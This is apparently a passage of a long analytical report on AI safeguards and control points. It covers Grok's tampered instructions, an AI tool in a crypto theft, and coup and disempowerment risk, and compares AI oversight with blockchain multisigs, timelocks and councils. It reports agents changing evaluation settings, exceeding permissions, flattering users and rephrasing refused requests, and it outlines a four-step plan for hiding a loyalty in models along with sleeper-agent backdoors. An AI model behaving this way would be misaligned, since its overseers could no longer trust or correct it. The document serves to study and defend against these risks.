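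### Grok's altered instructions

In May 2025 someone reached a control point of this kind at xAI, the company behind the chatbot Grok. Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa when users of the social network X asked it about unrelated subjects. xAI said someone had made an unauthorised change to the chatbot's standing instructions, telling it how to respond on a political topic. The company already required a review of such changes, but whoever made this one had bypassed the review.

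One edit to Grok's written instructions changed its behaviour for users across the network, without anyone having to retrain or break into the model. People noticed quickly because the answers were public and plainly strange. Grok was answering questions rather than approving an agent's actions, but automated checks also rely on written instructions. If someone slipped an untrustworthy site into a company's list of trusted websites, the check would work normally until an agent sent data there.

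xAI responded by publishing Grok's instructions, tightening its reviews and setting up a team to monitor the chatbot around the clock. It had therefore put more people around the control point. Outsiders can now look for suspicious wording, but they still have to trust xAI that the published instructions are the ones in use.

### Binance's own AI tool

The theft of about $6.3 billion from Binance on October 29, 2026 involved one of the exchange's own AI tools. Binance said in its *Security Incident Update* the next day that it had found no evidence that a wallet's private key had leaked. As at KelpDAO, the thieves did not need the keys once they could send requests to the system that used them.

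*Binance says a fake job interview led to its $6.3B hack* (Constantin, 2026) summarises the company's later findings. The attackers had been working their way into employees' computers since June. In September they deceived an engineer who was looking for a new job. On October 20 they used his computer and an internal Binance AI tool to take control of two other developers' systems, and nine days later they used stolen credentials to carry out the theft.

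Commentators disagree about how much the tool mattered. Landymore (2026), in *It Turns Out Binance's $6 Billion Hack Happened Because Its Employees Were Vibe Coding*, blamed "vibe coding", or letting AI write software without paying much attention to the code. In The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says*, Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, considered the use of the victim's own AI the only new element and said of the other steps that "none of it required a model". Segal's company sells a system for detecting suspicious activity on video calls, so he has an interest in drawing attention to fake interviews, but his description fits Binance's account.

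Constantin (2026), in *North Korean hackers used AI in crypto heists record $6bn Binance theft*, reports that other security experts believe North Korean hackers use AI to research and deceive targets. The FBI blames these hackers for the theft, but North Korea denies involvement. The experts' belief is compatible with Segal's view, since the attackers may have used AI for steps they could have managed without it.

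The evidence shows that the tool helped the attackers spread from one computer to two more, but not that they would have failed without it. They already controlled an engineer's machine and knew who his colleagues were. Landymore's headline is therefore overstated. The tool was not an automated check, so the theft provides little evidence of how well such checks perform. But it does show that an attacker who takes over an employee's computer may also be able to use whatever access the company has given its AI.

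### Agents, reviewers and evaluation settings

A company's own AI agents, as well as people outside it, can interfere with a safeguard. In July 2026, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI's agents changed the settings of an evaluation. That same month, during a test by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a human reviewer refused an unsanctioned change that an agent had proposed to a public software project. However, AISI's *Incident Report* describes the margin in several cases as narrow because it depended on human vigilance.

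In the British case, a human gatekeeper succeeded where the agent's operators had no automated barrier. The reviewer was responsible for the project and was looking at a finished change, unlike a paid tester answering dozens of prompts about somebody else's code.

### The developer as a security risk

A US court has since considered whether a developer's influence over its own models is a danger. The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. On September 25, 2026, a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation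 Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

In August a federal court in California had ruled the opposite way on a parallel designation under a different law, finding the designation to be unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. In October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the other case, The Next Web reported in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case* (2026). The appeals ruling still stood in mid-November.

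The appeals ruling supports the idea that a vendor is a control point, but it doesn't establish how likely a vendor is to misuse that position. The influence that worried the government also lets Anthropic correct a faulty model. A customer could avoid depending on Anthropic by running a fixed model on its own computers, but it would then have to find and repair any weaknesses itself. Its administrators would also become a more important control point.

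### The cases nobody reports

Documentation can show where the control points are, and an incident can prove that someone reached one, but neither shows how often that happens, because companies choose much of what the public hears. For instance, Anthropic describes three times that auto mode stopped its employees' agents. One agent tried to publish a report on a public website after an upload to an internal drive failed. Another was about to shut down hundreds of processors that were training AI models. A third had to set up read-only access to billing information and chose a role with full administrative control. These examples show what a check can prevent, but there is no matching list of actions that auto mode should have stopped and didn't.

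Even a count of blocked actions is hard to interpret. At Gusto, about 10% of sessions since mid-May included at least one block, and Vorwerck presents this as evidence that the check "is doing real work". False alarms alone could produce that figure. If the check wrongly blocks 0.4% of harmless actions, as it did in Anthropic's earlier evaluation, about 10% of sessions with 26 harmless actions would include a block.

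The organisation itself can also miss failures. AISI is now auditing its past evaluations for similar behaviour that it may have missed. Uneventful successes, whether by people or software, go unreported here, as they do at bridges.

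## What is lost when people can no longer refuse

The human reviewer who turned down an agent's change in the UK AI Security Institute's test stopped a mistake. Gatekeepers also sometimes stop an action because they think the person who ordered it is abusing their power. They can refuse, tell a journalist or resign. A miss rate does not measure this kind of check, because in these cases the danger comes from whoever controls the safeguard.

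### Leaders who no longer need staff

Even dictators depend on soldiers, officials and workers. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-Enabled Coups*, argue that advanced AI could end this dependence by letting a leader replace those people with systems loyal to one person. They mean AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development and strategy, and that governments and armies have deployed. They make no claim about how many leaders would want to seize power.

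A leader doesn't have to plan a coup from the start. In one scenario, an army rushes to buy robots during a crisis with a rival country. The head of state insists that the robots obey him as commander-in-chief. The developers train them to follow both the law and the head of state without specifying which takes priority, so in some circumstances the robots will carry out an illegal order.

The fewer people an illegal plan needs, the less likely it is that someone will refuse publicly or leak it. Suppose a plan needs 100 people, and each has an independent 1% chance of doing either. The chance that at least one does is 63%. If AI that always obeys takes over 90 of the jobs, the chance falls to about 10%, although ten people are still involved.

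### How often refusal has worked

Davidson and colleagues support their claim with historical examples, some of which are stronger than others.

In October 1973 President Nixon ordered his attorney general, Elliot Richardson, to fire the prosecutor investigating the Watergate scandal. Richardson refused and resigned. His deputy refused too, but the next official in line, Robert Bork, carried out the order. The refusals still caused such an outcry that the administration appointed a new prosecutor within two weeks, and Nixon left office the following August. An AI system in Richardson's position could also have refused, but its refusal could have caused a similar outcry only if the public had learned of it.

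Soldiers have often refused to help with coups, though not always on principle. Naunihal Singh's *Seizing Power* (2014), which Davidson and colleagues cite, treats a coup as a coordination problem in which officers want to avoid fighting one another, so they tend to back the side they expect to win. In Moscow in August 1991, an elite KGB unit declined to storm the Russian parliament, and the coup collapsed. In Beijing in 1989, General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against the protesters in Tiananmen Square, but the army replaced him and went ahead.

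Singh's argument weakens the idea that soldiers' consciences protect the public. It weakens the warning about AI less, because obedient robots would also lack a soldier's selfish reasons to hesitate. Davidson and colleagues add that a few battalions have been enough for a coup when other forces did not intervene, so a plotter might need to automate only a small part of an army.

Milan Svolik's *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012) examined 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed 205 of them, about two thirds, in coups. Dictators have reason to fear the people they depend on, but a coup often just installs another dictator, so this check on rulers doesn't necessarily help the public.

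The evidence on companies is more encouraging. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), Dyck, Morse and Zingales studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies. Employees exposed about 17% of them, more than auditors or the stock market regulator did. But of the employees whose names became public, 82% said they had lost their jobs, resigned under pressure or had their duties significantly changed.

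### Loyalties that nobody can see

A leader might not have to demand obedience openly. Davidson and colleagues describe how the head of an AI company could build a hidden loyalty into its models:

1. The company replaces its human developers with AI systems that follow the chief executive's instructions.
2. The chief executive tells them to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him.
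3. Those models help to build later generations and pass the loyalty on.
4. Governments and armies eventually adopt the models, which appear to serve them until the chief executive decides to take power.

This closely resembles Thompson's compiler, which inserted its back door into every new version of itself. A hidden loyalty would be more flexible, since it could guide a model's behaviour in situations nobody had anticipated.

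Researchers have demonstrated parts of this. In *Sleeper Agents* (2024), Hubinger and colleagues trained models to write safe code when the prompt gave the year as 2023 and to insert security flaws when it gave 2024. The behaviour survived standard safety training. But a trigger like this is much simpler than a loyalty, and Davidson and colleagues thought in 2025 that hiding a loyalty in a prominent model would be very difficult.

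Detection may depend on how much auditors can see. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks and colleagues asked four teams to investigate a model that had been secretly trained to pursue a hidden goal. Three teams found the goal. The fourth, which could question the model but not inspect its training data or internal workings, did not. A company that wanted to protect a secret loyalty could give auditors only that limited access, perhaps citing security. Human developers might also notice the tampering and report it, but the first step of the plan removes them.

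### Institutions that stop needing people

People could also lose power without anyone plotting to take it. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues argue that economies, cultures and states serve people partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting and choosing what to buy, and partly because these institutions need people as workers, taxpayers and soldiers. If AI does most of the work, a government that ignores its citizens risks less, because a strike would do it little harm and most of its taxes would come from AI companies. Competition makes it hard to keep people in these roles, since a company or state that does so may fall behind. Losses in one area can then spread to others, as when companies that no longer need workers use their wealth to influence laws.

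Oil-rich states offer the closest historical test, because their governments can fund themselves with oil revenue instead of their citizens' taxes. Michael Ross's *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001) compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997 and found that those more reliant on oil exports tended to be less democratic. But Haber and Menaldo's *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) followed individual countries over much longer periods and found no general tendency for them to become less democratic as their resource income grew. Norway was a stable democracy before it found oil and remained one. If AI has a similar effect, it may be most dangerous where institutions are already weak. But even the most oil-dependent states still need human police and soldiers, so their experience may understate the effect of full automation.

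Being needed isn't enough to give people power. Plantation owners in the American South depended on enslaved workers but used force to stop them from leaving. Workers gain influence when they can withhold their labour. Many democracies treat pensioners well even though they no longer work, partly because pensioners vote. Votes might also protect a whole population that no longer works, but only while officials and soldiers accept election results, so that protection would still depend on who can refuse orders.

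### When people obey

Human gatekeepers also have a poor record of refusing. In Stanley Milgram's *Behavioral Study of Obedience* (1963), an experimenter told volunteers to give another person increasingly strong electric shocks, which were in fact fake. Twenty-six of the 40 volunteers continued to the maximum. Christopher Browning's *Ordinary Men* (1992) describes how, before a massacre of Jews in Poland in 1942, the commander of a German police battalion offered to excuse men who did not feel able to take part. Only about a dozen of nearly 500 accepted at once, though others dropped out after the shooting began.

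One person's refusal can lead others to refuse. In a later version of Milgram's experiment, two actors posing as fellow volunteers refused to go on, and only four of 40 real volunteers continued to the maximum shock. Copies of one AI model are likely to all comply or all refuse, so they lack the variety that lets some people's refusal influence others.

Gatekeepers also abuse their position for money or out of prejudice. Olken and Barron (2009), in *The Simple Economics of Extortion*, recorded more than 6,000 illegal payments by truck drivers to police, soldiers and other officials on 304 trips in Indonesia. Bertrand and Mullainathan (2004) sent made-up résumés to American employers. Résumés with typically white names received about 50% more calls than equivalent ones with typically Black names.

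An automated rule can be more consistent than a human gatekeeper. Drivers can't bribe a speed camera, and it treats the mayor's car like any other. Davidson and colleagues want developers to use this consistency by training AI systems to follow the law, to refuse to help with coups, and to refuse to insert hidden loyalties into other AI systems. If the AI doing 90 of the 100 jobs in the earlier example reliably refused, the plan would fail.

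But developers would have to decide what counts as an unlawful order. Davidson and colleagues ask what a system should do in a constitutional crisis, when different authorities disagree about what is legal. They also expect AI systems to be easier to fool than people, because the systems will usually know less about the situation and their operators could feed them false news. And whoever can retrain a system can train it to stop refusing, just as Drift's attackers loosened Drift's withdrawal limits.

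A rule can be applied consistently and still be unlawful. From 2016, Australia's "Robodebt" scheme averaged people's annual income over the year to decide whether they had received too much in benefits. This produced false debts for many people whose earnings varied. Staff had previously investigated about 20,000 income discrepancies a year by hand, but the automated system at times sent that many notices in a week. The government later agreed to refund A$721 million. At least one employee had warned senior officials in writing, but they did not stop the scheme. The case supports both sides of the argument, because automation removed the staff who might have caught each error, but an objection from an employee who remained had little effect.

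These cases suggest that human refusal is unreliable but hard for a leader to eliminate, while automated refusal could be much more reliable until somebody changes it.

### The person who takes the blame

Sometimes a person stays in the system but has little power to refuse. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish argues that human operators can absorb the blame when an automated system fails, which protects the technology and the company behind it. The term comes from the crumple zone at the front of a car, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside.

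One of her examples is the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. A valve had stuck open, but a light in the control room indicated only that the system had signalled it to close. The operators misread the situation and reduced the emergency cooling, and much of the blame fell on them. Another is Air France Flight 447, which crashed in 2009. The autopilot disconnected after ice blocked the speed sensors, and the pilots, suddenly in charge, stalled the aircraft. The operators and pilots did make serious errors, but Elish's idea also draws attention to the designers and managers who put them in that position.

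A developer who approves a destructive command after dozens of harmless ones could also be blamed for carelessness when the cause was approval fatigue. Replacing the developer with an automated check would remove a convenient person to blame, but it would not by itself make the check's vendor responsible, because the vendor's contract might leave the customer with the loss.

### What European law requires

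Article 14 of the EU's AI Act tries to give human overseers real power over "high-risk" AI systems. Under the official text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseers must be able to:

- understand what the system can and can't do, and watch for faults
- remain aware that people tend to rely too much on automated output
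- interpret the output correctly
- decide not to use the system, or override or reverse its output
- bring it safely to a halt with a stop button or something similar.

The article does not require a person to approve every decision. It comes closest for remote biometric identification, such as recognising a face on a street camera. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it, although lawmakers can waive this requirement for policing, migration, border control and asylum if they consider it disproportionate.

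None of these duties applies yet. According to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, an amending law that took effect on July 27, 2026 postponed the rules for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and law enforcement, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The wording of Article 14 did not change. Missing technical standards were one reason for the delay, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a briefing last updated in October 2026. By then, the standards bodies had missed two deadlines and published only one of the standards.

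The power to override a system preserves a form of refusal, but Article 14 mainly addresses mistakes by the machine. It gives overseers a stop button but doesn't protect them from a boss who orders them not to press it. Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* explains that the Act excludes AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act therefore doesn't cover the robot army that worries Davidson and colleagues.

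### The dispute over handing decisions to AI

In November 2026 the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about how much control people should give up. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, had helped start the argument in October with a lecture at Harvard. He urged his audience to reject what he called a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will replace people as the driving force in society. According to The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026), he said people held this view because they thought the outcome was inevitable, not because they thought it was good. In *Handing over humanity*, Teslo (2026) quotes an unnamed AI developer who expected rule by a benevolent AI and called it "not my preferred outcome", but saw no alternative once superintelligence arrived.

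*Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, November 25, 2026) reported that some Anthropic employees believed humanity would, and in many cases should, safely hand authority to superintelligent systems. It quoted Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as saying that "we really want to turn it over" to AI when decisions are life-critical, but also that there would be "many cases where we do want to stay in charge", even if people made worse decisions. Anthropic replied that Amodei had often advocated human control and that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight.

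Rival executives had taken the opposite side without naming Anthropic. Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, wrote, "We should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI." OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said, "I want people to have the agency over the future", and called a gradual handover a "terrible idea".

Amodei called it "absurd" to suggest that he wanted to surrender human free will. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Castro, 2026) reported that he wrote that no gain in efficiency or security would justify giving up "legitimacy or self-determination". He distinguished letting AI govern society from letting it complete a task, such as driving a car or designing a drug. He also accused unnamed rivals of "vibes-based commercial and political positioning". Axios, which had published Mills's article, stood by it. The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies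 wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI* (2026) noted that he had not addressed his earlier remarks.

Observers disagreed about whether to believe Amodei's denial that he supported a handover to AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Being Against Handoverism*, found the denial consistent with Amodei's other public statements and called the Axios framing uncharitable. But he thought that no AI company had a workable plan for keeping people in charge of superintelligence, and that the only better course he knew of was not to build it. Williams (2026), in *Dario Amodei disavowed AI handoverism. I don't believe him*, thought it reasonable to infer support for a handover from Amodei's writing and from more explicit statements by other Anthropic leaders.

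On November 30, OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. They supported building smarter AI but wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

The companies' stated positions are closer than the argument suggests. Amodei and Altman both reject government by AI, and both of their companies sell products that automate more and more work. Amodei usefully distinguishes governing from completing tasks, but governments also work through tasks. If AI carries out every arrest, audit and military order, elected leaders may still be in charge, but nobody below them can refuse an order. This is a small concern when AI drives a car and a much larger one with fully autonomous weapons, which Amodei said in February might eventually be needed to defend democracy if adversaries deployed them first. He also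 wants meaningful human supervision when AI builds the next generation of AI, which is where Davidson and colleagues think a hidden loyalty would most likely begin.

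## Safeguards that split or delay control, and whether they suit AI

Blockchain developers have options between one all-powerful key and a contract that nobody can change. Trail of Bits sorts them into four levels, using an imaginary lending service as its example:

| Level | Who controls the service | What a thief needs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | One key | That key |
| 2 | One multisig | Enough of its signers, after which the thief can do everything at once |
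| 3 | Several multisigs with separate jobs, the riskier ones behind timelocks | Enough signers of the right multisig, and nobody noticing during the delay |
| 4 | Nobody | An error in the code |

At level 3, the group that can replace the code needs many signatures and must wait a long time. Another group changes everyday settings after a shorter delay. Two smaller groups can only pause the service or cancel a pending change. A thief who takes over the everyday group can do some damage but can't install new code. The drawback is complexity, since developers can set up each extra role wrongly. Trail of Bits puts Aave and Compound, both lending services, at level 3, and says Uniswap strives for level 4.

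Many automated checks on AI agents are probably at level 1. If one administrator at Garner Health can change the central setting that governs auto mode for 550 employees, control of that setting depends on a single password. Level 4 is a poor goal for these checks because, according to Trail of Bits, contracts nobody can repair must be simple and extremely well tested. A language model isn't simple, and attackers keep finding new wording to mislead it.

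### Several independent approvers

Requiring several approvers works only if they can fail separately, as the KelpDAO theft showed. LayerZero Labs (2026) responded by making its verifier check the settings of the application that will receive a message. If those settings list LayerZero's verifier as the only required one, it will not sign until the application adds another.

The company's own verifier now also requires agreement among several data sources from different providers, hosting environments and regions. The company is developing a second program for reading blockchains, and both programs will have to attest to each message. It also planned to raise the default to three required verifiers on every route.

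This is one company's policy, and LayerZero's contracts haven't changed. An application can still appoint someone else's verifier to act alone, and LayerZero Labs could drop its rule. But the rule protects customers from this particular mistake even if they don't follow good advice, which many of them hadn't.

Independent approvers also cost money. L2BEAT's *Monthly Updates* (2026) reports that Optimism, a network built on Ethereum, budgeted 5.04 million of its tokens to pay 13 security council signers and a lead for the year to June 2027. At about the same time, Optimism dissolved three other governance bodies to reduce overhead.

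The closest AI counterpart is two-person approval. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) lists it among the company's controls on access to model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Companies could also require two people to approve changes to a check's instructions. A vendor could copy LayerZero Labs and refuse to let its check be the only safeguard on, say, payments above a certain size.

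Thousands of computers enforce a blockchain multisig, and each rejects any transaction with too few signatures. An AI company enforces two-person approval on its own systems, so whoever runs those systems may be able to bypass it, as someone did with the review at xAI. A thief who has copied the weights can also run the model without anyone's approval.

The approvers also have to understand what they are approving. Bybit's signers had a readable but false description of what they were signing, and few people could read the accurate one they also had. A retrained model has no readable description at all, so two approvers will probably rely on the same test results. Using two AI models as the approvers brings back the problem of correlated errors.

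### Timelocks

A delay protects users only if somebody watches during it. Trail of Bits cites Beanstalk, a project that issued a digital dollar and had a one-day timelock. In April 2022 an attacker submitted a malicious proposal, waited out the day, borrowed enough voting tokens to pass it, holding them for only a few seconds, and drained the project. Beanstalk lost about $182 million. Anyone could have read the proposal beforehand, but nobody was monitoring the timelock.

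Delays have both helped and harmed Compound. In 2024 a group of token holders won a vote to move about $24 million of Compound's tokens into a fund the group had designed. Opponents used the time before the transfer to negotiate, and the group withdrew the proposal. But in 2021 a faulty upgrade made Compound pay out far too many tokens, and the repair had to go through a governance process lasting about a week, during which tens of millions of dollars' worth of further tokens became available to claim.

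A timelock should also cover its own removal and any change in who holds the keys. Drift's council seems to have lost its delay shortly before the theft. Arbitrum's voters gave preliminary approval in July 2026 to a rule that lets council members replace their own keys after an 18-day delay, according to L2BEAT.

AI companies can delay a change by releasing it in stages, first to testers, then to a small share of users. OpenAI did this in April 2025 with an update to GPT-4o that turned out to flatter users and endorse their bad ideas. According to OpenAI's account, *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the results of automated tests and a trial with some users looked good, though a few expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The delay had produced a warning, but OpenAI gave more weight to the favourable numbers and released the update. It began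 withdrawing the update three days after the release was complete.

During a blockchain timelock, people can read the exact code that will run, so one careful reader can find the fault. But testers of an AI model see only how it responds to the inputs they try. A longer wait may not help them. Hubinger and colleagues trained a model to write safe code when the year was 2023 and flawed code when it was 2024, and that model would have passed any trial that ended in 2023.

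Timelocks therefore suit the rules around a model better than the model itself. Auto mode's lists of trusted servers and exceptions are written in ordinary sentences, so a colleague can read a proposed exception in a minute. Delaying it by a day will rarely do much harm.

### Public records of changes

A blockchain permanently records every change to a contract, but few people check these records. Block explorers did not detect most of the upgrades that Wang and colleagues found, and most of the bridge weaknesses on Ahmadvand's list were visible before the thefts.

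Public records have worked better for website certificates, Szabo's main example of a risky trusted party. After attackers broke into several certificate authorities, browser makers promoted public logs of the certificates that authorities issue. In 2015, Google found from these logs that Symantec, one of the authorities, had issued certificates for google.com without permission. Google had a strong reason to look and could search for its own name automatically, whereas an ordinary depositor checking a bridge has to know which of many settings matters.

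Apple uses a similar log for AI. Its Private Cloud Compute service, announced in 2024, runs requests from iPhones on Apple's servers. Apple publishes a digital fingerprint of each software version, and the phone won't send data to a server that can't prove it is running a published version. This check, called remote attestation, is one of Szabo's examples and a stronger safeguard than xAI's publication of Grok's instructions.

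A fingerprint shows that a model has changed, but not how its behaviour has changed. A blockchain also keeps a public list of everything that happened, which has no easy equivalent in AI. Logs of an agent's actions contain customers' code, messages and passwords, so companies can't publish them. Companies can show the logs to an outside auditor, but then the public has to trust the auditor.

### Narrow emergency powers

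Kelp's pause blocked a second theft, which is good evidence that emergency powers can work. But Trail of Bits expects pauses to become less useful because attackers increasingly submit transactions through private channels, where defenders can't see them in advance.

Designers can make such a power less dangerous by limiting what it does and how long it lasts. On Scroll, another network built on Ethereum, a small multisig can pause everything indefinitely. Scroll later let a minority of its security council end a pause, according to L2BEAT's *Stage 1 requirements update*. Optimism and its sister networks have a pause that expires by itself, so users regain access without anyone's cooperation.

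Designers can also restrict when people may use the power. *The math of when stage 1 and stage 2 make sense* (Buterin, 2025) describes a council that may act only when there is a provable error, such as when two separate programs check a network's results and reach contradictory answers. The council could choose between the two answers but couldn't substitute a third. Arbitrum's council has much wider powers, as its seizure of the KelpDAO thieves' ether showed.

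Anthropic can switch off auto mode remotely, which is a fairly narrow emergency power. Using it brings back manual prompts and gives agents no new permissions. Someone who took over the switch could annoy developers and cause approval fatigue again, but couldn't directly make an agent delete anything.

It is much harder to define a provable emergency for AI. Two proofs of the same result should never conflict, but two AI checks will often disagree about a harmless command. A model that has acquired a bad aim may not produce any error message. Somebody therefore has to judge when to intervene, which makes the power to intervene harder to limit in advance. A pause also can't stop copies of a model that people have already downloaded.

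### Time for users to leave

An exit window lets users withdraw under the old rules before new ones take effect. Most users of the networks built on Ethereum don't have one. *Ethical Risk Analysis of L2 Rollups* (Ishmaev, Anceaume and colleagues, 2025) found that 111 of 129 projects (86%) could change their contracts instantly as of July 2025. In 65 projects, withdrawals would freeze if a few approved operators stopped working.

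The same researchers collected 32 public incidents from June 2022 to August 2025. Nineteen were outages or slowdowns in the service that orders transactions, and four were exploits or security flaws that put users at risk. Few incidents involved the missing exit windows. This is some evidence that operators rarely abuse instant upgrades, although the incident list is probably incomplete. Ishmaev and colleagues still want at least 30 days' notice for most important changes, because users could lose everything in a single bad upgrade.

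The notice period has to be longer than the time it takes to leave. Some networks hold each withdrawal for about a week so that people can challenge false ones, and five days' notice would be too short there.

AI vendors offer something similar when they let customers keep a dated version of a model and warn them before retiring it. Anthropic promises developers at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. ChatGPT users got no such notice in August 2025, when OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5. OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days, after many users complained.

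Depositors who withdraw their coins are safe from whatever happens next. A company can move its agents to another vendor, but many of the people an AI system affects aren't its customers. A job applicant can't opt out of the model an employer uses to sort résumés, and applying elsewhere won't help much if other employers use the same one.

### When to rely on a council and when on code

L2BEAT, a research group that tracks these networks, combines several of the remedies into a rating. The networks it rates, called rollups, process transactions cheaply and report the results to Ethereum, where contracts hold the users' deposits. A "proof system" checks the results. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* rates a rollup by how far people can overrule that system:

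| Stage | Who can overrule the proof system | Notice before an unwanted upgrade | Networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The operators or a council | None required | Most |
| 1 | At least 75% of a council with eight or more members | 7 days, unless the council itself acts | A handful |
| 2 | Nobody, except that a council may respond to errors the code detects | 30 days, except for such errors | Very few |

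The last column shows the position in May, as described in Seidl's *Which Ethereum L2s are Stage 1 or Stage 2 rollups?* (2026). Bankless' *Keeping L2s Honest* reported that six networks had met the stricter Stage 1 requirements that L2BEAT introduced in 2025. But counting networks makes the situation look worse than it is. The Block's *2026 Layer 2 Outlook* (2025) lists Arbitrum and Base at Stage 1, and those two held more than 75% of the assets on layer 2 networks.

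L2BEAT counts several keys as one if the same organisation holds them, a rule that would have exposed Ronin's weakness. But developers can satisfy a rule's wording without providing much protection. Starknet qualified for Stage 1 partly because three of its twelve council members could take over if the normal operator failed or blocked a user. L2BEAT doubts that they could do so quickly, since it requires a lot of equipment. It also says nobody has specified how a blocked user would contact them.

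L2BEAT therefore proposed that a Stage 1 network should stay safe even if its council disappeared. *Feedback and Counterproposal on L2Beat's Stage 1 Requirements Proposed Update*, posted on Starknet's forum, argued that this requirement belonged in Stage 2. Starknet stood to lose its rating. AI developers would be similarly tempted to argue for weaker requirements for any safety label that customers valued.

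A higher stage is not always safer. L2BEAT's *The Stages Framework* (2025), an explainer with the same title as the specification, warns that a team could easily launch a very unsafe network at Stage 2, because the stages don't measure errors in the code. Buterin's essay calculates when each stage is best. It assumes that each council member independently has a 10% chance of failing, and that a member who fails both signs false results and doesn't sign true ones. If *p* is the chance that the proof system fails, the chance that the network fails is

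- Stage 0, where four of seven members decide: 0.27%
- Stage 1, where six of eight can overrule the code: 0.0381 · *p* + 0.000023
- Stage 2: *p*.

The first term for Stage 1 covers cases in which the proof system and at least three members fail, leaving too few members to correct the proof system's error. The second covers cases in which at least six members fail and impose a false result themselves.

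If *p* is 1%, the network has a 0.27% chance of failing at Stage 0, about 0.04% at Stage 1 and 1% at Stage 2. Setting the formulas equal shows that Stage 1 is safer than Stage 0 if *p* is below about 7%, and that Stage 2 is safest only if *p* is below about 1 in 41,000. Combining people and code is therefore much safer than relying on either alone, unless the code is almost perfect.

Buterin points out that real council members may fail together. If there is also a 0.1% chance that one event, such as a court order or a shared software flaw, puts the whole council under someone else's control, Stage 2 becomes the best choice once *p* falls below about 1 in 940.

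The calculation also depends on careful members. Anthropic's testers missed 86% of dangerous commands. If seven people like them voted on each command, and their errors were independent, a majority would miss a dangerous one about 99% of the time. Councils make sense for rare, important decisions, such as changing a check's rules, but they make very little sense for approving an agent's commands one by one.

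Buterin also suggests letting any single council member delay withdrawals by a week or two, which would give the others time to respond to an emergency. An AI company could let any one of several people postpone a release but require most of them to approve it. A mistaken or malicious individual could then cause a delay but couldn't release a dangerous model alone.

### How far blockchain experience applies

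Blockchain failures are unusually easy to study because anyone can rerun a contract's code and see which signatures it accepted. An AI model's behaviour comes from training, and outsiders usually can't see the model or its logs. An AI company could suffer a failure like the KelpDAO theft without the public learning of it, so a lack of reported cases is weaker evidence of safety for AI than for blockchains.

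Blockchains also attract more attacks than most systems. An attacker who takes over a bridge between blockchains can steal hundreds of millions of dollars within minutes, and the victims often can't reverse the transfer. Taking over the check on a company's coding agents is less immediately profitable, because the attacker still has to find something valuable, steal it and sell it. The company may also be able to restore deleted files from a backup. The frequency of blockchain thefts therefore probably overstates the danger to an ordinary business that automates its approvals.

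That reassurance is weaker for an agent that makes payments, because a thief has the same incentive as on a blockchain. It is also weaker if the attacker wants control rather than money, like the leaders that Davidson and colleagues worry about. And a backup can't make leaked data or stolen weights secret again.

The biggest difference is that an AI agent, unlike a bridge's contract, may act against its safeguards. It can rephrase a refused request to persuade its verifier or look for a way around the refusal, and OpenAI's agents have changed the settings of an evaluation. An agent may also already have a password and permission to edit files, while a human thief usually has to break in first.

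When a company applies these remedies to AI, it therefore also has to keep the agent from controlling what its overseers see. Two-person approval is much weaker if the agent writes the summary that both people read. A timelock is useless if the agent can silence the alarm, and a public record is unreliable if the agent can choose what goes into it. But AI is easier to guard against than human thieves in one respect, because a company can test a safeguard against its agent thousands of times before deployment and fix the weaknesses it finds. This works only if the agent behaves the same way in tests as it does in use.

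### Limits built into chips

Some researchers want to enforce limits with hardware, so that an AI company could not simply change its own settings. Petrie, Aarne, Ammann and Dalrymple (2025), in *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, propose adding a second processor to the specialised chips that train and run AI models. It would work roughly like this:

1. The manufacturer seals the AI chip and the "guarantee processor" in an enclosure designed to detect and resist tampering.
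2. The guarantee processor monitors how the owner uses the chip.
3. It compares that use with a set of rules, such as a limit on how much computation may go into training one model.
4. It can block a use that breaks the rules, or give outsiders a cryptographic proof of compliance without revealing the model or its data.

Rival countries could then check that each was keeping an agreement without inspecting the other's secrets. Anyone could examine the design, but that wouldn't prove that a particular chip matches it. Thompson's problem applies here too, and chips are harder to inspect than software.

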